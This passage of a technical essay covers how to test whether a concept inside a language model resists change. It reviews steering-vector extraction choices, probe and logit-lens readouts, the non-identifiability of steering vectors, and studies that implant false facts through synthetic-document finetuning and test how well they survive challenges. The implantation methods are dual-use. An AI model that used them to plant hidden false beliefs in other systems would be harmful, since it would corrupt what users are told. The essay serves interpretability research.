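Nadaf also trained a small neural network as a probe on the same unsteered activations, and it found more than the lens did. Nadaf compared the probe with a network trained on shuffled answers, to see how high a network could score without using the input properly. The probe found usable information in five of the ten cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, it reached 91.2%, compared with 8.1% for the lens and 34.6% for the shuffled control.

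The remaining five may not all be invisible. Three of them involved naming an object's colour. There are so few colours that the shuffled control scored 88% to 99%, which left almost no room for a real probe to do better.

The count of ten against three also doesn't show which kind of gap is more common in general. Steering worked in 68 of the 72 combinations, so at most four could have been readable but not steerable. The models could already do most of the tasks and steering only had to prompt them to do so, which is a much easier test than correcting a long chain of medical reasoning.

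The ten cases are a reason to try steering in a test of resistance even when the readout detects nothing. They also limit what a researcher can infer when a readout stops detecting a concept after a counter-intervention. If the readout is the logit lens, a trained probe may still detect the concept, and the concept may still affect the model's output.

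## How the verdict depends on the interventions chosen

A concept can look immovable because the researcher tried the wrong interventions, even if every control gives the expected result. When Davarmanesh and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, changing only the extraction token raised the success rate for fears from 9.3% to 74.5%.

### One choice of token, 512 concepts

The concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, personas such as Aristotle, experts such as a number theorist, moods, and "topophiles" (people who love a particular place). For each concept, the researchers used 400 prompts that asked for the model's thoughts on a general statement, such as "Truth is objective". Half the prompts first told the model to take on the concept, for instance by speaking as someone who is afraid of marriage.

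Every prompt ended with four formatting tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The researchers extracted a direction from one token's activations at each layer. They then added these directions at every layer but the first while the model answered new questions. In the main comparison, they found the directions with a recursive feature machine. This method trains a nonlinear model to tell the two sets of activations apart and takes the direction along which its prediction changes most.

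To score a concept, they asked the steered model five questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer fitted the concept. They tried several steering strengths and kept the best result for each question. The percentages below average these scores over all the concepts in a class, so 60% could mean that every concept succeeded on three of the five questions, or that 60% of the concepts succeeded on all five and the rest on none.

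| Class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Token chosen by attention | Same, with graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 72.7 | 91.5 |
| Topophiles | 76.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 77.9 | 95.6 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 24.7 | 62.5 | 33.4 | 62.7 | 93.6 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 13.5 | 54.7 | 33.9 | 78.6 | 96.5 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
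| Average | 61.3 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 78.2 | 94.8 |

No single token was best for every class. The closing marker, which earlier work had used throughout, was the best fixed choice for moods, experts and personas but almost never worked for fears.

For the last two columns, the researchers chose a token separately at each layer. Attention heads give every earlier token a weight, and the researchers picked the formatting token that gave the most weight to the instruction. They compared tokens by the highest weight found on any prompt. When they used the average over prompts instead, the score for topophiles fell from 77.9% to 52.7%.

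An instruction may strongly affect the activations for some statements and barely affect them for others, so the researchers used graded labels. They labelled each prompt that contained an instruction with the attention weight instead of 1. They also tried ten strengths instead of six, which gave each question more chances to succeed. But the original labels still averaged about 78% with a similarly extended range of strengths, so the extra attempts don't explain the improvement.

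The choice of token often mattered more than the extraction method. A plain difference of means scored 72.5% on fears with the opening marker and 5.9% with the closing one. Not every improvement carried over to other models. In Llama-3.1-70B, graded labels lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5%, and they matched the original labels only when the researchers tripled the training data.

These tests measured whether steering could induce a concept, not whether it could suppress one. But opposing steering and direction removal use the same directions, so a poor choice of token would probably weaken them too. The problem also affects single traits. Zeng and colleagues classed one trait as intractable with their standard extraction method, then recovered it with a different method.

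### Different vectors with the same effect

Finding a direction that steers well does not show that the concept lies along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't single out one steering vector, because infinitely many others would have the same effect. For a small push at one layer,

change in logits ≈ αJv

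where J, the Jacobian, records how much each logit changes when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. If later layers ignore some vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ steers exactly as v does.

Two vectors that steer a model equally well can give different results when their directions are removed. Suppose that later layers use only the first of two coordinates. Steering with (1, 0) then has the same effect as steering with (1, 3). But if the activation is (2, 0), removing the direction of (1, 0) leaves (0, 0), while removing the direction of (1, 3) leaves (1.8, −0.6), so later layers still receive 90% of the original signal. A researcher who had chosen (1, 3) because it steered well would wrongly conclude that the concept withstands removal.

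The proof assumes that the model's functions are smooth, the prompts are varied, and the push is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. It also assumes that steering can affect the output and that later layers ignore at least one direction. Finally, it treats the ignored directions as the same for every prompt, although J changes from one prompt to the next.

A language model has far more logits than activation coordinates, so it may not have any direction that later layers ignore completely. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many such directions exist in practice, since the activations in Llama-3.1-8B varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But that measures how activations vary, not how the output responds to a change, and they acknowledge that they didn't verify a connection between the two. They also used only 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt,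 the activations could vary along at most 199 directions in any model.

Their experiments covered five traits, such as politeness and formality, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other, which they count as negligible. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had.

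Venkatesh and Kurapath found that replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length changed the logits more, with a ratio between the two changes of 0.47 to 0.73. But geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71, because two vectors of equal length at right angles are √2 times that length apart. Qwen's ratios were all close to this value, while Llama's were lower, which is better evidence that Llama's later layers respond weakly to the added vectors.

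In one comparison, difference-of-means vectors pointed in very different directions from the vectors along which the activations varied most, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32. Yet the trait scores from steering with the two kinds differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Similar scores can mean that both vectors work or that neither does, so each also needs to be compared with the unsteered model.

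The experiments therefore support the claim that quite different vectors can produce similar trait scores, but not that the vectors are exactly equivalent. This matters for a test of resistance because changing the behaviour with one vector doesn't show where the concept lies, and failing to change it leaves many other vectors untested. A researcher can reduce the problem by extracting directions in several ways, removing them all together, and comparing the result with a control edit of matched size.

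### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers met the same difficulty earlier. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Many proposed defences withstood the attacks their developers tried. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated a range of published defences by studying how each one worked and designing attacks against it. In the same year Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed a standard set of different attacks as a minimum test for new defences.

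A standard set makes results comparable and rules out the weakest claims, but a defence that passes may still fail against an attack outside the set. The same reasoning applies to concepts, where the counter-intervention takes the place of the attack. A concept is immovable relative to a set S if

largest true shift under any intervention in S < d

Adding an intervention to S can raise the largest shift but can't lower it. A new intervention can therefore overturn a verdict of "immovable", and once that happens, adding more interventions can't restore it. For example, if removing the cooking direction at every layer really reduces recipe answers by 12 points, the concept still counts as movable after ten more interventions that have no effect.

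Measured shifts contain errors, so a researcher may have to withdraw a success that fails to replicate. When a new intervention succeeds, a claim about the original, smaller set of interventions remains true, but any broader claim based on that set is refuted.

### Claims beyond the interventions tried

The claim that no intervention on the activations could change a model's behaviour is almost always false. Suppose a model is writing a recipe, and a researcher has recorded its activations from another context in which it explained dice. At each new token, the researcher replaces the final layer's activation with the one recorded at the same point in the dice explanation. This gives the model the same next-token probabilities it had in that explanation, so it writes about dice. The edit is useless as a correction because it copies in another answer, but it shows that a claim about untried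 interventions has to limit the kind of edit, for instance by its size or by how much it may copy from another text.

Some mathematical results cover a whole family of methods. Belrose and colleagues' theorem on equal class means, for example, applies to every linear probe, including ones nobody has trained. But it only covers what probes can detect, so it doesn't establish whether behaviour can change.

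In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa goes further and describes conditions in which "no steering method can work". He tests each layer in two ways. One is the logit lens, scored by how often the correct word comes out on top. The other trains a small neural network to adjust the activation before the model's final step reads it. The combination leads to one of three predictions:

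- If the lens finds the answer, difference-of-means steering should work.
- If only the network finds it, simple steering should fail, but a nonlinear method might work.
- If neither finds it, no method should work at that layer.

For sequences such as the days of the week, the network decoded the answer from Gemma-2-2B with over 90% accuracy by layer 5, while the lens decoded nothing until about layer 18. Steering had an effect at layer 24 but not at layer 13. Across 24 families of concepts and five models, the lens's best accuracy predicted the effect of steering with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. When concepts that scored about zero on both measures were excluded, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but was still at least 0.84 in the other three.

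Billa's results can help choose a layer, but they don't prove that any concept is out of reach. The experiments covered only single-token answers, and other methods might succeed where the lens and one small network failed. Nadaf's results also count against relying on the lens, since steering could often produce the right capital in a model where the lens rarely decoded it.

The lens can also mislead in the other direction. It recovered the answers in a gender task half the time, but steering barely changed them. Billa suggests steering had little room to improve the answers because "she" already had a probability of about 0.4. But under Shafran and Geva's formula, a small push should have the most effect near that probability.

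Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. For a prompt to match steering, the steering vector would have to move one of these points exactly onto another, which has probability zero.

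The proofs apply to random vectors and to differences of means between sets of at least two prompts. A vector designed to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next. The proofs assume smooth functions, ordinary random initial weights and a finite number of training steps. They do not cover quantized models, which store numbers at low precision.

The theorem rules out a prompt that produces exactly the same activations as steering, but a prompt could still produce similar behaviour. Even adding a vector a billionth as long as the activation would produce a state that no prompt can reach, yet the model's answers would stay the same. In one experiment, worked examples in the prompt made a model's behaviour more like its steered behaviour, while its activations moved further from the steered ones. Text and steering can thus produce similar behaviour through different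 activations, so a test of resistance can't substitute one for the other.

Statistics can support a more modest claim about interventions that were not tried. If a researcher draws 29 interventions at random from a defined family and all of them fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 10% of that family would succeed. With 300 failures, the limit is about 1%. The calculation applies only to random draws, but researchers usually pick interventions by judgement, as Liu did with his 29. In a large family, even 1% may be many interventions.

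### Beliefs under pressure from text

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, show how a test of resistance can go beyond editing activations. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time, and then challenged them with text. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

They used three methods to implant each fact. The first was a system prompt, chosen as the most effective of 20. The second, mechanistic editing, made targeted changes to the model's internal record of individual facts. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

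The researchers challenged the model by telling it that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

Under this pressure, the model gave up beliefs from prompts and mechanistic editing but mostly kept those from synthetic documents, often arguing back. Qwen3-32B also kept its beliefs from synthetic documents when the researchers had it reason for longer before answering.

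The exceptions were facts that plainly contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Testing the belief only with physics problems would have missed this weakness.

The scoring may have hidden some of the effect of pressure. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. If pressure turned a confident false answer into a hedged one, that answer would not be counted. A test of resistance should report ambiguous answers separately.

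*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a method between prompting and training each fact into the model. The model was trained on documents paired with facts in its prompt, so that it would treat facts in the prompt as true. It believed these facts more strongly than with ordinary prompting, but less firmly under pressure than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact, and the belief did not survive several turns of push-back.

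Implanted beliefs are also good test cases for a set of interventions, because the researcher knows how each belief got into the model. A prompted belief can serve as a positive control, since it should be fairly easy to shift. A plausible belief implanted through synthetic documents is harder to shift, so it tests whether the interventions can reverse more than a superficial change.

### Building the set

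Varying the interventions strengthens the test more than adding similar ones. Liu's 29 configurations all added fixed vectors, so a single weakness of fixed vectors could explain why they all failed. The table gives a more varied set for the model steered towards cooking.

| Mechanism | Example | Why it may work when others fail |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector | Steer against cooking | It can push past the point where the concept is absent |
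| Removing directions | Erase cooking at every layer | It adapts to how much of the concept each activation contains |
| Replacing activations | Copy some from an answer about dice | It needs no estimated concept direction |
| Ablating components | Switch off heads that write cooking, and their backups | It acts before the concept spreads |
| Nonlinear editing | Train a network to correct each activation | It can make a different change in each context |
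| Changing the text | Rewrite the start of the answer | It affects many tokens at every layer |

The last row matters because new reasoning text succeeded where activation edits mostly failed in Okcu and colleagues' grid world. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) intervenes on routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many smaller networks. Changing the routing steered a model towards religion and money but did not change its language. Someone who tested only that intervention would class language as immovable, although a user can often change it with a simple request. Retraining is another possible intervention, and a report that leaves it out should limit its claim to interventions on a model with fixed weights.

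Each intervention then needs its own tuning on development prompts, because a badly tuned one doesn't add much to the test. Tuning steering means trying several extraction tokens, layers and strengths, in both directions. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* found that some concepts go from too little steering to too much within a narrow range of strengths, so widely spaced strengths can miss the useful range.

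The positive control should resemble the target. In the 512-concept comparison, directions from the line break scored 96.9% on moods and 12.1% on fears. A researcher who studied fears but used a mood as the positive control would have concluded that the procedure worked.

The researcher should design some interventions after seeing the first ones fail, as happened with attacks on image classifiers. If the cooking reading falls and then recovers at a later layer, the researcher can freeze the heads that restore it. If the reading stays low but the model keeps writing recipes, the next edit can cover other tokens or the text already written. The researcher can also train a vector to reduce recipe answers, within the limits on strength and damage, instead of estimating it from contrasting prompts. The researcher should test each new design on fresh prompts, because they chose it after seeing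 the results on the old ones.

It also helps to hold back one intervention that works by a different mechanism from the rest. The researcher tunes it on a concept known to be movable, writes down a provisional verdict on the target, and only then runs it on the target. If it moves the target concept, the original set was too narrow and the verdict is wrong for the enlarged set. If it fails, the verdict gains a little support. Either way, the intervention is now part of the set, so another round would require a new held-back intervention.

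Finally, the researcher should set a stopping rule in advance and report it. For example, the search might end after five new designs in a row fail to beat the largest reduction so far, or when the computing budget runs out. The researcher should report which of these ended the search and list every attempt, including abandoned ones. The order of results also matters. If the threshold is 5 points and successive designs reduce recipe answers by 1, 2 and then 4 points, a further design might succeed, even if all three results are bounded. There is less reason to continue after reductions of 1, 0 and 1.
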